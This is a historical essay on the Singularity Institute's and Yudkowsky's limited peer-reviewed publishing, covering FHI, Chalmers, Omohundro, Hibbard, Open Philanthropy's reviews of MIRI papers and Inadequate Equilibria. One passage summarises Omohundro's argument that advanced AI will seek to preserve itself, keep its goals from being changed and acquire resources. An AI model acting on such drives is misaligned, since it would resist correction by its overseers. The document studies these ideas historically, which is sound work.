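Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The Singularity Institute published no journal papers in its first ten years. *Three new papers on AI risk* lists five peer-reviewed publications for the institute from 2000 to 2011, all of them book chapters or conference papers, and four of the five are by Yudkowsky. If the list is right, referees reviewed and approved his chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

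The comparison overstates FHI's record on AI risk, because its early papers were mostly about other subjects. Its first major project, paid for by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. According to Sandberg, FHI's members had discussed the risks of AI for years, but AI wasn't a core part of their academic research until Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI kept growing. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. So Oxford's researchers also published little about AI risk in journals in the 2000s, and Yudkowsky's opinion of referees can't explain that.

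This was partly because of money. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong commenter who said that FHI had too few private donors, so it had to chase academic grants and do less relevant work to win them. Having to satisfy academic funders therefore pushed FHI towards journals and away from AI.

Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) didn't especially admire academic life. Sandberg lists "the normal academic game", credentials and mainstream acceptance among the things they played down. FHI's *Archived Papers* includes technical reports that it issued itself from 2008 onwards. In the later years an administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails read and written to get one small grant paid into FHI's account. The staff still sent papers to journals. Their complaints were mainly about narrowness and bureaucracy, while Yudkowsky went further and questioned whether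 academics could recognise a good argument at all.

### Chalmers, Omohundro and Yampolskiy

David Chalmers was already one of the best-known philosophers of mind when he published *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), a 59-page article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on the idea that machines might design ever more intelligent machines. He remarked that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had not been as fascinated by the subject as one might expect, and that most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. The academic exceptions he named were Bostrom, Robin Hanson, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

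Chalmers suggested, without offering evidence, that the "highly speculative flavor" of the idea might have caused the resistance. He also pointed out that I. J. Good, the statistician who set out the basic argument in 1965, was an eminent academic, and that his article was largely unappreciated at the time. Good's standing helped him get published but didn't lead other academics to take up the idea.

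What Chalmers did with the argument shows how a professional makes a speculative idea fit for a journal. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
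3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise is conditional on nothing getting in the way, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers also took "before long" to mean within centuries, whereas Yudkowsky had predicted in a 1996 article that the singularity would come by 2021, though he had since marked the article obsolete. The longer timescale made the claim much easier to defend, and Chalmers thought the claim was still interesting.

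The institute contributed a good deal to the paper. It prompted Chalmers to think further about the subject by inviting him to speak at its 2009 Singularity Summit, and he thanked Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman for comments. He acknowledged that others, especially outside universities, had discussed the main themes many times before, and said he wanted to bring those themes to the attention of philosophers and scientists.

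Chalmers succeeded. The journal devoted two special issues to the article, and Uziel Awret, who introduced the first, listed contributions from Daniel Dennett, Hanson, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and others. Chalmers counted 26 contributions when he replied to them. Some weren't impressed, including one contributor who thought that extending past economic growth led to the same conclusion and saw little value in the added analysis. A university record lists the article as peer-reviewed, with 427 citations. Chalmers's fame may have helped with the referees, since experiments have found that referees favour well-known authors. It certainly helped to attract 26 replies, which an unknown author with the same three premises could hardly have expected.

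Shulman's first journal article, written with Bostrom, also came out of the symposium. *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists conference papers and institute reports in 2009 and 2010, then journal articles in 2012, 2014 and 2016, each co-written with Bostrom. This pattern is what one would expect if outsiders mainly lacked an academic partner. But Kaj Sotala, who had no doctorate and joined the institute's staff in late 2012, had a paper of his own in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* that year. Such a specialist journal was probably easier to get into than most, but an outsider could evidently publish in one.

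Stephen Omohundro had a doctorate in physics and had been a computer science professor, but by 2007 he no longer held a university post and was running his own company. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI will try to improve itself, protect its goals from being changed, preserve itself and acquire resources, unless its designers counteract these tendencies. He put the paper on his website in November 2007 and published it the following year in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis. A bibliography entry places it in the conference's workshop on ethical and futurological questions. This was a friendly venue, because workshops usually review papers lightly and Ben Goertzel, one of the volume's editors, was also the Singularity Institute's director of research.

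Omohundro's paper became part of the academic literature without first appearing in a leading journal. One critic answered that intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour, Shulman wrote an institute report about the paper in 2010, and Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is closely related to it. A 2016 AI workshop paper presented a mathematical model of the drives in which the intuition held, at least for simple agents.

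Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute. In a Q&A with UofL News, he says that he finished his PhD in 2008, on detecting programs that played online poker, and then worried about how capable such programs would become. He recalls the subject as "science fiction" with "no funding, no journals and no conferences". He must mean that it had no journals of its own, because *Topoi*, a refereed philosophy journal, accepted his paper with Joshua Fox, "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence", in 2012. Yampolskiy and Fox called most work on machine ethics misguided. They wanted researchers to build systems with human-friendly values and to prove that the systems would keep those values even while rewriting themselves. Their position was very close to Yudkowsky's programme, and it included an attack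 on the academic field that would have supplied many of the natural referees for such work.

### A rejection and some ridicule

The best-documented rejection from these years was of a paper by Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) warned that intelligent machines could end the rough equality of intelligence among people, and called for a political movement to regulate their goals. He submitted the paper to a symposium on machine ethics run by AAAI, the main American society for AI research. The organisers turned it down and offered him a poster and a short abstract instead.

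Hibbard posted a reviewer's comments with his own answers. The reviewer said that the paper covered too much in too little space and made too many false or questionable statements, such as that intelligence is the ultimate source of power in the world. The reviewer also saw a near contradiction in machines that would both take part in society and serve human happiness, but did not call the subject silly. Hibbard answered that taking part doesn't mean having equal standing. He was right about that, and right that the reviewer had named no actual error in the background sections. But "intelligence is the ultimate source of power" is a sweeping claim, and asking an author to defend it is an ordinary part of a referee's job.

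Hibbard also criticized the symposium as a whole. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he wrote that all but one of the papers on how to build ethical machines used formal logic, and that none considered machines that learn from rewards. He thought the symposium had also neglected the practical dangers, and he knew of at least two rejected papers that discussed them, his own and one by "a well-known writer on AI ethics". He didn't name the writer, and the description fits Yudkowsky as well as other people. If it was Yudkowsky, gatekeeping played at least a small part in his absence from peer review.

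Referees could be too generous as well. Hibbard's 2001 article "Super-Intelligent Machines" proposed teaching machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, and building that into them as their basic motive. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the proposal had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and argued that it would end in disaster, because such a machine might fill the universe with things that only looked like smiling faces. The journal was *Computer Graphics*, whose editors had no particular reason to know an expert on the subject. This gave Yudkowsky a fair reason to think little of peer review. The refusal in 2005 was only a setback for Hibbard, who had two papers in the proceedings of the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence.

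Most of the ridicule came from newspapers. In November 2012 the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price and the astrophysicist Martin Rees announced a centre to study threats to human survival. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) reported the plan soberly, but the Oxford blog Practical Ethics collected headlines about killer robots and a "'Terminator centre'", generally illustrated with red-eyed robot heads. *A robot overlord's most dangerous quality is not necessarily malevolence*, on the website io9, reported that Price wanted to bring the subject "forward in the respectable scientific community". The site said it was anxious to see whether anyone would take him seriously, but the centre went ahead.

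Ten years later Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, argued that scientists who warn of unfamiliar catastrophes may face disapproval both as doomsayers and for their unconventional views. He thought this dangerous, because wrongly dismissing such a warning could do so much harm. Sandberg also remembers "sneers of derision" at many of FHI's topics. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom joked that his colleagues' superhero costumes blended in with the scholarly gowns at Oxford, where their odd interests were safe from ridicule. An outsider with a website lacked that protection, and might have held back a paper for fear of being laughed at.

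By 2014 critics were examining the arguments more carefully. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, addressed the arguments in Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) and disputed the claim that it is especially hard to get a machine to behave ethically. The subject was also attracting journal readers. A conference in Oxford in December 2012 led to a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, which included a paper by Omohundro. Readers downloaded the issue's papers about 20,000 times in the first year.

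### The article for *Communications of the ACM*

In June 2012 Muehlhauser was waiting to hear whether *Communications of the ACM* would take the article he had written with Bostrom. It was probably "Why We Need Friendly AI", which *Three new papers on AI risk* later listed as forthcoming in *Think*, a Cambridge journal that publishes philosophy for general readers. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) announced the article's publication there in December 2013. The bibliographic record for *Why We Need Friendly AI* gives the year as 2014 and the length as seven pages.

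Neither author seems to have said publicly whether the computing magazine refused the article or they withdrew it. If an editor found it too philosophical, as Muehlhauser had feared, or too short to answer all the usual objections, then it was refused for poor fit, the most ordinary reason. Going elsewhere delayed the article by about eighteen months and lost it a readership of computing professionals, who were closer to the AI researchers Yudkowsky most wanted to reach. Having an Oxford professor as coauthor apparently didn't prevent this.

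### Posts, training and distrust

Counting only journal articles about the prospects or dangers of very advanced AI, the people in this comparison look like this at the end of 2012:

| Researcher | Doctorate | University post | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chalmers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yampolskiy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hibbard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omohundro | Yes | No | No |
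| Shulman | No | No | Yes, with Bostrom |
| Sotala | No | No | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | No | No | No |

All four people with posts had published in a journal, compared with two of the four without. This is weak evidence that posts mattered. If the two people who hadn't published were picked at random from the eight, both would lack a post in six of the 28 possible pairs, or about 21% of the time. The sample is also skewed, because most of these people are in the table for having published something that others noticed, so a lecturer who wrote about AI risk in 2006 and gave up after three rejections wouldn't appear in it.

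Journals published papers on superintelligent machines by 2010, and by 2012 they had published papers whose argument was close to Yudkowsky's own. These cases are few, but they are enough to show that the subject was not unpublishable, at least by then. There is much less evidence for the years before 2010, since "Astronomical Waste" is not mainly about AI and Hibbard's first article appeared in a graphics journal. People at FHI disliked a good deal about academic life and published anyway, so that milder kind of distrust wasn't enough to keep a researcher from publishing.

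It's much harder to say why a university post helps. In the inequality pB − C > A, a post raises B and lowers C together, and nobody in the table had one of these advantages without the others for long enough to separate their effects. Omohundro came closest, because he had the training but no employer who counted papers, and he settled for a workshop and his own website. His case fits the idea that the career reward matters more than the skill, but it is only one case.

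People who think well of universities are more likely to take a doctorate and apply for academic posts, so FHI's staff were never a random sample of people worried about AI. Sandberg also complains that Oxford's rules made it impossible for FHI to appoint anyone without a conventional academic background, which would have excluded Yudkowsky whatever he thought of peer review. Yudkowsky still spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. He also wrote a refereed chapter with Bostrom on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge handbook, which he would have turned down if he had objected to peer review on principle.

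Distrust may have affected him most in 2002, when it was one of his reasons for refusing to get a degree. Without a degree, he had no training in writing papers, no prospect of a post and nothing to gain in his career from a journal article. So even if he stayed out of journals in 2008 only because he found papers slow and difficult to write, distrust could be part of why he found them difficult.

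## The institute's turn to papers and what referees said, 2013 to 2018

When the Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013, it turned to technical research. Muehlhauser, still its director, wanted the change partly because academics paid much more attention to technical work than to essays on strategy. Over the next few years, its staff wrote papers that specialists could judge, and some of those judgements are public.

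### What the institute published

MIRI first published technical reports, which it could issue without an editor's approval. In 2013 it released a 93-page report by Yudkowsky on how quickly a self-improving AI might gain in ability. It released several more after a workshop in May 2014, and by early 2015 there were at least eight.

Refereed papers followed. Nate Soares, who had by then succeeded Muehlhauser as director, replied to a grantmaker's reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). His reply cited twelve recent papers by the institute's researchers and their co-authors. The table sorts the twelve by where they had appeared by September 2016. It leaves out an erratum, a blog post and a grant proposal from the same reference list.

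| Year | Conference | Workshop | Journal | Preprint or draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2016 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Soares cited six papers in refereed venues from three years, or two a year. By the LessWrong tally, the institute had five refereed publications in its first twelve years, or about 0.4 a year. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Soares cited only what he needed for his argument, and the actual later rate was probably higher. The lack of journal articles matters less than it would in philosophy, since AI researchers send much of their work to conferences.

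Yudkowsky didn't write or co-write any of the twelve papers. The institute's research staff wrote them, and most of that staff had been hired fairly recently. The institute spent $1.65 million in 2015. If a lack of money and skill had been the main obstacle before, one would expect roughly this pattern of reports first, then refereed papers once there were people to write them. Yudkowsky's low opinion of academia hadn't obviously improved, but it didn't stop the organisation he had founded from submitting work.

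The habit of submitting papers didn't last. The four articles that MIRI lists for 2025 are three preprints and a technical report.

### The argument with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three friendly critics, Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, to discuss strategy. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary that all five had approved.

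Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was much too hard for Yudkowsky and a small team of his own trainees. Karnofsky wanted it to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant academics working on it independently. Yudkowsky said he would like this idea more if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody first learning to build an unfriendly one.

They also disagreed about how to get academics started. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a clear description of a problem in English would be enough, because academics are trained to turn it into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky called such people "miracles" and didn't want to rely on them. He expected to have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem himself before he could hand it to anyone.

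His example was the Löbian obstacle, which concerns an AI that acts only on what it can prove and wants to replace itself with an improved version. To fully trust the new version, the AI would have to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. But a theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that its own proofs are always trustworthy, so the AI can't fully trust a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky said he had never thought this was a major obstacle to building AI, but he valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on.

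Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky say this several times and still thought he meant that it was a small obstacle AI builders would have to overcome. In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) also released, Yudkowsky is baffled that the point is so hard to get across. A sympathetic computer scientist had misunderstood the purpose of the institute's main line of research after several conversations, so a referee who had only the paper had little chance of understanding it.

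Yudkowsky expected little from academics because, he said, people who proposed designs for Friendly AI almost never tried to break them the way a computer security expert would. Karnofsky replied that researchers criticise their own ideas all the time when they take a subject seriously, and that few people yet took this one seriously. Steinhardt mentioned that his adviser yelled at him for not criticising his own ideas enough. Amodei found Yudkowsky's argument circular, because all of its examples came from Friendly AI, a field that hardly existed. When Amodei asked for an example from another field, Yudkowsky offered only the training of computer security people.

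Yudkowsky then said he had no firm theory of why academics failed at this, and that he trusted the observation more than any explanation of it. That is more modest than his position in 2008. But how people talk casually outside their own subjects is poor evidence of what they would do in a funded field where rivals would look for their mistakes.

At one point he gave a more specific reason, saying that a lot of his strategy came from the thought that "Foresight tried academic engagement and it didn't work." The Foresight Institute promoted Eric Drexler's ideas about nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky had used chemists' treatment of Drexler as his main example when he refused to get a degree in 2002. Amodei had looked at some of Foresight's technical ideas and thought they were wrong. If Amodei was right, Yudkowsky had spent at least eleven years drawing a lesson about academic prejudice from a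 case in which the academics may have had good reasons for their view.

Muehlhauser was puzzled that anybody thought the institute was avoiding academics, since engaging them was a large part of his job. Yudkowsky noted that he had just given a lecture at MIT. Muehlhauser suspected that the deeper disagreement was about whether to keep work on Friendly AI secret, because somebody could use it to build a dangerous AI sooner. That risk is a reason to avoid journals regardless of how referees behave, and in 2018 the institute withheld most of its new results because of it.

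Steinhardt returned to the problem of communication three months later, in a January 2014 conversation (MIRI, 2014). He thought that "inferential distance", the number of steps between what a speaker and a listener already accept, wasn't the institute's biggest problem with other researchers, and that differences of culture and language might matter more. He would have started from software that people already relied on and the harm it does when badly engineered. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, but said that some people weren't excited by that framing.

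### Open Philanthropy's reviewers

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then led, had to decide how much money to give the institute. It asked the institute for its best results from the previous 18 months and received five. Four technical advisers, including Steinhardt and Amodei, divided up the four written papers so that two advisers read each one. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result was still confidential, so only the adviser Paul Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey assessed it.

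The selection was skewed because Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to learn what an extra researcher might contribute. The reviewers didn't see "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", the paper that Soares thought would impress them most. It appeared that year at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a respected conference.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews, five of them from outsiders. The outside reviewers answered questions about novelty, correctness, significance and how hard the results would be to reproduce, but gave no scores.

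"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" did best. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wrote it with Ramana Kumar, a major contributor to HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer. They tackled the Löbian obstacle by giving each version of a program slightly stronger assumptions than its successor. A version that assumes n + 1 very large infinite sets can trust what a successor proves by assuming n of them, so the chain of upgrades can have any finite length the designer chooses. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project and found the paper exceptionally well written. The reviewer mainly regretted that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

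"Inductive Coherence" got less favorable reviews. It concerns the probability of mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. For instance, ordinary probability theory says the chance that the 10^100th digit of π is 7 must be 0 or 1, since the answer already follows from the definition of π, but a sensible person would say about 1 in 10. The paper sets out conditions that such probabilities should satisfy as a reasoner thinks for longer, and gives a method that satisfies them. One outside reviewer couldn't see why these were the right conditions, and pointed out that the method's running time grew double-exponentially. The same reviewer had glanced at two or three other papers from the institute and thought the authors clever but without "computer science sensibilities". The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible answers and older ones didn't.

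"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" got the harshest reviews. It considers a forecaster who has to predict the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. If the nth result arrives exp(n) steps late, after a million steps the forecaster has seen only about 13 results and can't tell which strategy is best. The paper offered a proof that, under some strong assumptions, a forecaster can still do well eventually. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof. For example, it applied a bound that holds only for a number fixed in advance to a quantity that depended on chance. The reviewer thought the proof could be repaired with considerable effort.

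The two outside reviewers of that paper disagreed about nearly everything else. The first listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback and said that the paper misdescribed one and missed another, both of which already allowed for unbounded delays. The second knew of no previous paper on unbounded delays. One thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to find the results and a month or two to write them up correctly, while the other thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two. Only the first report would have alerted an author to the missing literature, so how much a paper gains from refereeing depends a good deal on the referee.

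Soares accepted most of the criticism. He called the more dismissive review of the delays paper quite good and agreed with nearly all of it. His colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications to the proof. Soares admitted that the notation was stranger than it needed to be because "we aren't natives to this subfield". He disputed the suggestion that a standard method would have worked, and pointed to an example in the paper on which that method fails. In a public response to the grant, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable and valued their detail, and nobody there attributed them to the reviewers' prejudice or stupidity.

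Before the reviews began, Soares had put the chance of a "good" verdict from outsiders at 20% for "Inductive Coherence", 8% for the delays paper, 25% for an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy and 10% for the HOL paper. If the four verdicts were independent, the chance of at least one good one was

1 − (0.80 × 0.92 × 0.75 × 0.90) ≈ 0.50

So one success in four was about what he expected, though he hadn't expected it to be the HOL paper. He based his forecast partly on earlier reviews of the institute's work from IJCAI, a leading AI conference. He said the reviewers there usually found the paper well written and correct, but couldn't tell whether the mathematics was hard or what it was for. None of the twelve papers he cited had appeared at IJCAI, so the conference had probably rejected at least one. This is stronger evidence of rejection than anything from the institute's first decade, and the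 reviewers seem to have rejected the work because they weren't convinced it mattered.

Open Philanthropy concluded that most of the institute's work took some technical skill but wasn't impressive. It compared the total to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It gave $500,000, but would have recommended $1.5 million a year for two years if it had been persuaded. It complained that the institute's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

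The institute had warned beforehand that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, their coolness is weak evidence against the work, because they would have responded about as coolly to good work. But the same argument could excuse bad work. Dewey, who had many of those long conversations and spent about 100 hours on the institute's research agenda, wasn't persuaded either. And the HOL paper impressed the one outsider who read it, without any conversation.

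Yudkowsky also said in advance that ideas usable in a safe AI would have very simple cores, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years. He said that the institute's mathematics looked difficult in places because the researchers were still confused. He was probably right that referees tend to reward difficulty. But a mathematician can reasonably ask how anyone outside the institute could tell a deep simple idea from a shallow one.

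Soares gave the best explanation of the mismatch. The institute deliberately chose problems that didn't suit the established methods of computer science, because it expected to add more there than on problems that academics would solve anyway. This is a sensible way for a small charity to choose its work, but it means sending papers to people who have chosen to work on other questions because they find them more interesting. In the inequality pB − C > A, the choice of topic had lowered p before the papers were written.

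### A decision theory in two versions

Under functional decision theory, the successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, you treat your choice as the output of a mathematical function and pick the output that gives the best results everywhere the function is computed, including in the mind of someone predicting you. Both theories recommend taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares posted a long paper on the theory in 2017 and submitted a version to a philosophy journal. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed it and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revision. Schwarz published his criticisms on his blog in December 2018, partly to explain why the theory was having trouble in academic philosophy.

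Schwarz thought a philosophy paper should make a significant point, explain it clearly, place it correctly in the existing literature and support it with coherent arguments, and that this one did only the first. Separately, he thought the theory was wrong. Suppose somebody threatens to ruin you by revealing a secret unless you pay $1. Under functional decision theory, refusing can be the right choice, because blackmailers tend to leave alone the sort of person who refuses. Schwarz objected that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose not to be. He granted that people known for refusing may do better in general, but he thought this bore on what kind of agent to be, not on which act is rational now.

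Defenders of the theory reject this distinction. A referee doesn't have to settle such a dispute, and Schwarz was willing to see a revised paper even though he disagreed with it. His report fits much better with Muehlhauser's 2011 warning that the institute's papers didn't engage with the literature than with the idea that referees shut out unfamiliar conclusions.

Soares had meanwhile written another paper on the same theory with Ben Levinstein, a professional philosopher. "Cheating Death in Damascus" takes its title from an old puzzle. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, in whichever city Death has predicted he will be, and Death predicts very reliably. Under causal decision theory, he should flee to Aleppo if he expects to stay in Damascus, but stay if he expects to flee, so the theory's advice is unstable. Under functional decision theory, he should stay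 and save the cost of the journey, since Death will be wherever he goes.

The *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most selective in the field, published "Cheating Death in Damascus" in 2020. The paper acknowledges that a complete version of its theory would need an account of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, and that it doesn't have such an account. Yudkowsky had run into much the same gap in 2009. So the gap didn't make the theory unpublishable, as long as the paper was frank about it and made a case that other philosophers could follow.

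The two papers differ in more than one way, so it's impossible to say how much of the credit for the acceptance belongs to Levinstein's training, the narrower argument or luck with referees. Leading philosophy journals reject most of what professional philosophers send them, so a single rejection is ordinary. But an editor and referees at a top journal did accept a paper on a theory that Yudkowsky had started on LessWrong. In 2009 he had suggested that such an acceptance would be of little use even if it happened.

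### "Logical Induction" and where the papers ended up

The confidential result in Open Philanthropy's review became "Logical Induction", by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues. It grew out of the two papers the reviewers had liked least. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relations between statements, so two claims that can't both be true never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. The method in the delays paper learns from patterns, such as how often a given digit turns up. Soares said that neither was very interesting alone, and that the simplest versions of the two fitted together surprisingly badly.

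Garrabrant's solution treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. A logical inductor sets its prices so that nobody using a reasonably fast strategy can win without limit while risking only a limited amount. The institute posted the full paper, more than 100 pages long, in September 2016. Less than a year later, a version appeared in the 2017 refereed proceedings of Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a conference for computer scientists, economists and philosophers who study reasoning. To publish it there, the authors had to make the paper much shorter and present it as work on the problem of logical omniscience, which is that standard theories treat a reasoner as already knowing everything that follows from what they know.

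| Paper | Form in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Conference paper, 2015 |
| "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" | Conference paper, 2016 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Preprint, 2016 |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Preprint, 2016 |
| "Logical Induction" | Preprint, 2016; short conference version, 2017 |
| "Functional Decision Theory" | Preprint, 2017, after which a journal rejected a version |
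| "Cheating Death in Damascus" | Journal article, 2020 |

Four of these seven papers reached a refereed venue in some form. The most common complaint about the other three was that readers of the two mathematical papers couldn't see what the results were good for. Their authors partly agreed, as they cared about those two papers mainly as steps towards "Logical Induction". All three were also criticised for missing literature, which a colleague in the right department would usually notice before submission. Kumar and Levinstein could catch such gaps in their own subjects. Bad prose doesn't explain the three papers' failure very well. Schwarz found the decision theory paper unclear, but one of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought "Inductive Coherence" much better written than the average conference submission.

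By this time referees judged the institute's work much as they judged anyone else's. This shows that the institute could get papers accepted without first persuading academics to share its view of AI, though it is little evidence of how referees would have treated Yudkowsky in 2004, before *Superintelligence* made the subject respectable.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

In September 2016 Karnofsky explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* why he had come to take AI risk seriously. He recalls that when he first heard the institute's ideas in 2007, he thought its lack of expert endorsements was the most important fact about it. In 2012 he still assumed that an important subject would have experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had strong arguments against it that they hadn't bothered to write down.

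Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. His friends' colleagues seemed uninterested in the institute's questions, or afraid that discussing them would look unserious, but they didn't necessarily have reasons for dismissing the risk. He had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it because its message was so close to what the institute had been saying without much success. Instead, the book got a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. The critics didn't produce the strong counterarguments Karnofsky had been waiting for.

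Karnofsky thought Bostrom's book stated the arguments more clearly and carefully than the institute had. This supports the view that the institute's writing had limited its influence, but Bostrom also had an Oxford post and a publisher, and machine learning had made great progress in the meantime.

By then Karnofsky also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a former FHI researcher who was the main investigator for the grant to the institute. Karnofsky thought this had influenced him only slightly. He evidently remained critical of the institute, since he published his change of mind in the same month as the grant and its unflattering comparison of the institute's work to a graduate student's. He now agreed with the institute about the problem but still doubted its solutions. A year later Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years.

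He concluded that no academic field was the natural place to look for experts on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about those risks than Bostrom and the institute's staff. If he was right, Yudkowsky had a better reason for doubting referees than any he gave in the Sequences. In 2005, an editor could have found referees to check the logic or philosophy of a paper on the subject, but hardly any who had spent much time on the subject itself.

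## Inadequate Equilibria on academic incentives, 2017

If AI risk mattered as much as Karnofsky had come to think, universities had left an important subject almost untouched for decades. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published in November 2017, explained in general terms how that can happen. In 2008 he had mostly criticised the rules scientists follow, but the book is about their incentives. In its examples, important work can go undone even when everyone involved is clever and well-meaning.

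In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky asks when a person can reasonably expect to do better than the experts. He takes most of his cases from economics and medicine, and little of the book is about AI.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky starts with share prices. A price is efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict which way it will move on average. It may turn out to be badly wrong, but you couldn't have predicted whether it was too high or too low. If you could, thousands of richer people could too, and they would trade on it until the opportunity was gone.

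An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can borrow it, sell it and buy it back later for less, and this selling pushes the price down. Nobody can do that with a particular house. If 20,000 over-optimistic buyers compete for 10,000 houses in a town, they set the price, and better-informed investors who expect prices to fall can only refuse to buy. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable because the investors can't profit from knowing that the price is wrong.

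A system is adequate if it does its job. A health system, for example, is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if nobody can point to a known, unused way of doing so. Systems are often both inadequate and inexploitable, meaning that outsiders can see the waste but can't get rich or famous by ending it.

Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression that the standard light boxes didn't relieve. He found no study of much brighter light, so he hung roughly 130 LED bulbs in their apartment, which seems to have mostly worked. He expected no money or fame from this, because many competent people already compete for both, while hardly anybody was competing to cure his wife. A reader later told him that his search had missed an online account by somebody who had already tried stronger light.

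### Where the failures come from

The book's central example concerns babies who have to be fed through a vein. For decades the standard American formula used soybean oil as its only fat. In one trial of babies who already had liver damage, 18 of the 49 who got soybean oil died or needed a new liver, compared with 4 of the 42 who got fish oil. Yudkowsky wrote a long dialogue in which a visitor from a better-run world keeps asking why nobody stops this. The answers fall under three headings.

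Sometimes the people who decide don't benefit from deciding well. Yudkowsky agreed with a group of economists who thought the Bank of Japan was keeping the money supply too low. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), illustrates the bankers' position with made-up scores. A banker who keeps money tight, the respectable policy, gets 10 points if the economy booms and 0 if it collapses. A banker who loosens it gets 10 for a boom and −10 for a collapse. Suppose tight money gives a 20% chance of a boom, and so an average score of 2. If loose money gives a boom with probability q, it suits the banker better only when

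10q − 10(1 − q) > 2, which means q > 0.6

A policy that doubled the chance of a boom would be excellent for Japan and still a bad bet for the banker.

Sometimes one person knows the answer but can't make others believe it. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the slang for a bad used car. Owners of good cars and owners of lemons both say their cars are good, so a buyer offers only $8,000 for a car worth $10,000. Some honest sellers then withdraw, and the average car for sale gets worse. Similarly, the few people who understood the fats in the babies' formula were competing for attention with everyone else raising an alarm.

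This part of the theory gives an outsider a reason to submit papers. A true warning about AI and a crank's warning can look much the same to a stranger, and the author can't fix that by insisting the warning is true. Peer review helps if referees approve good arguments more often than bad ones. Muehlhauser had made roughly this point to Vance in 2012.

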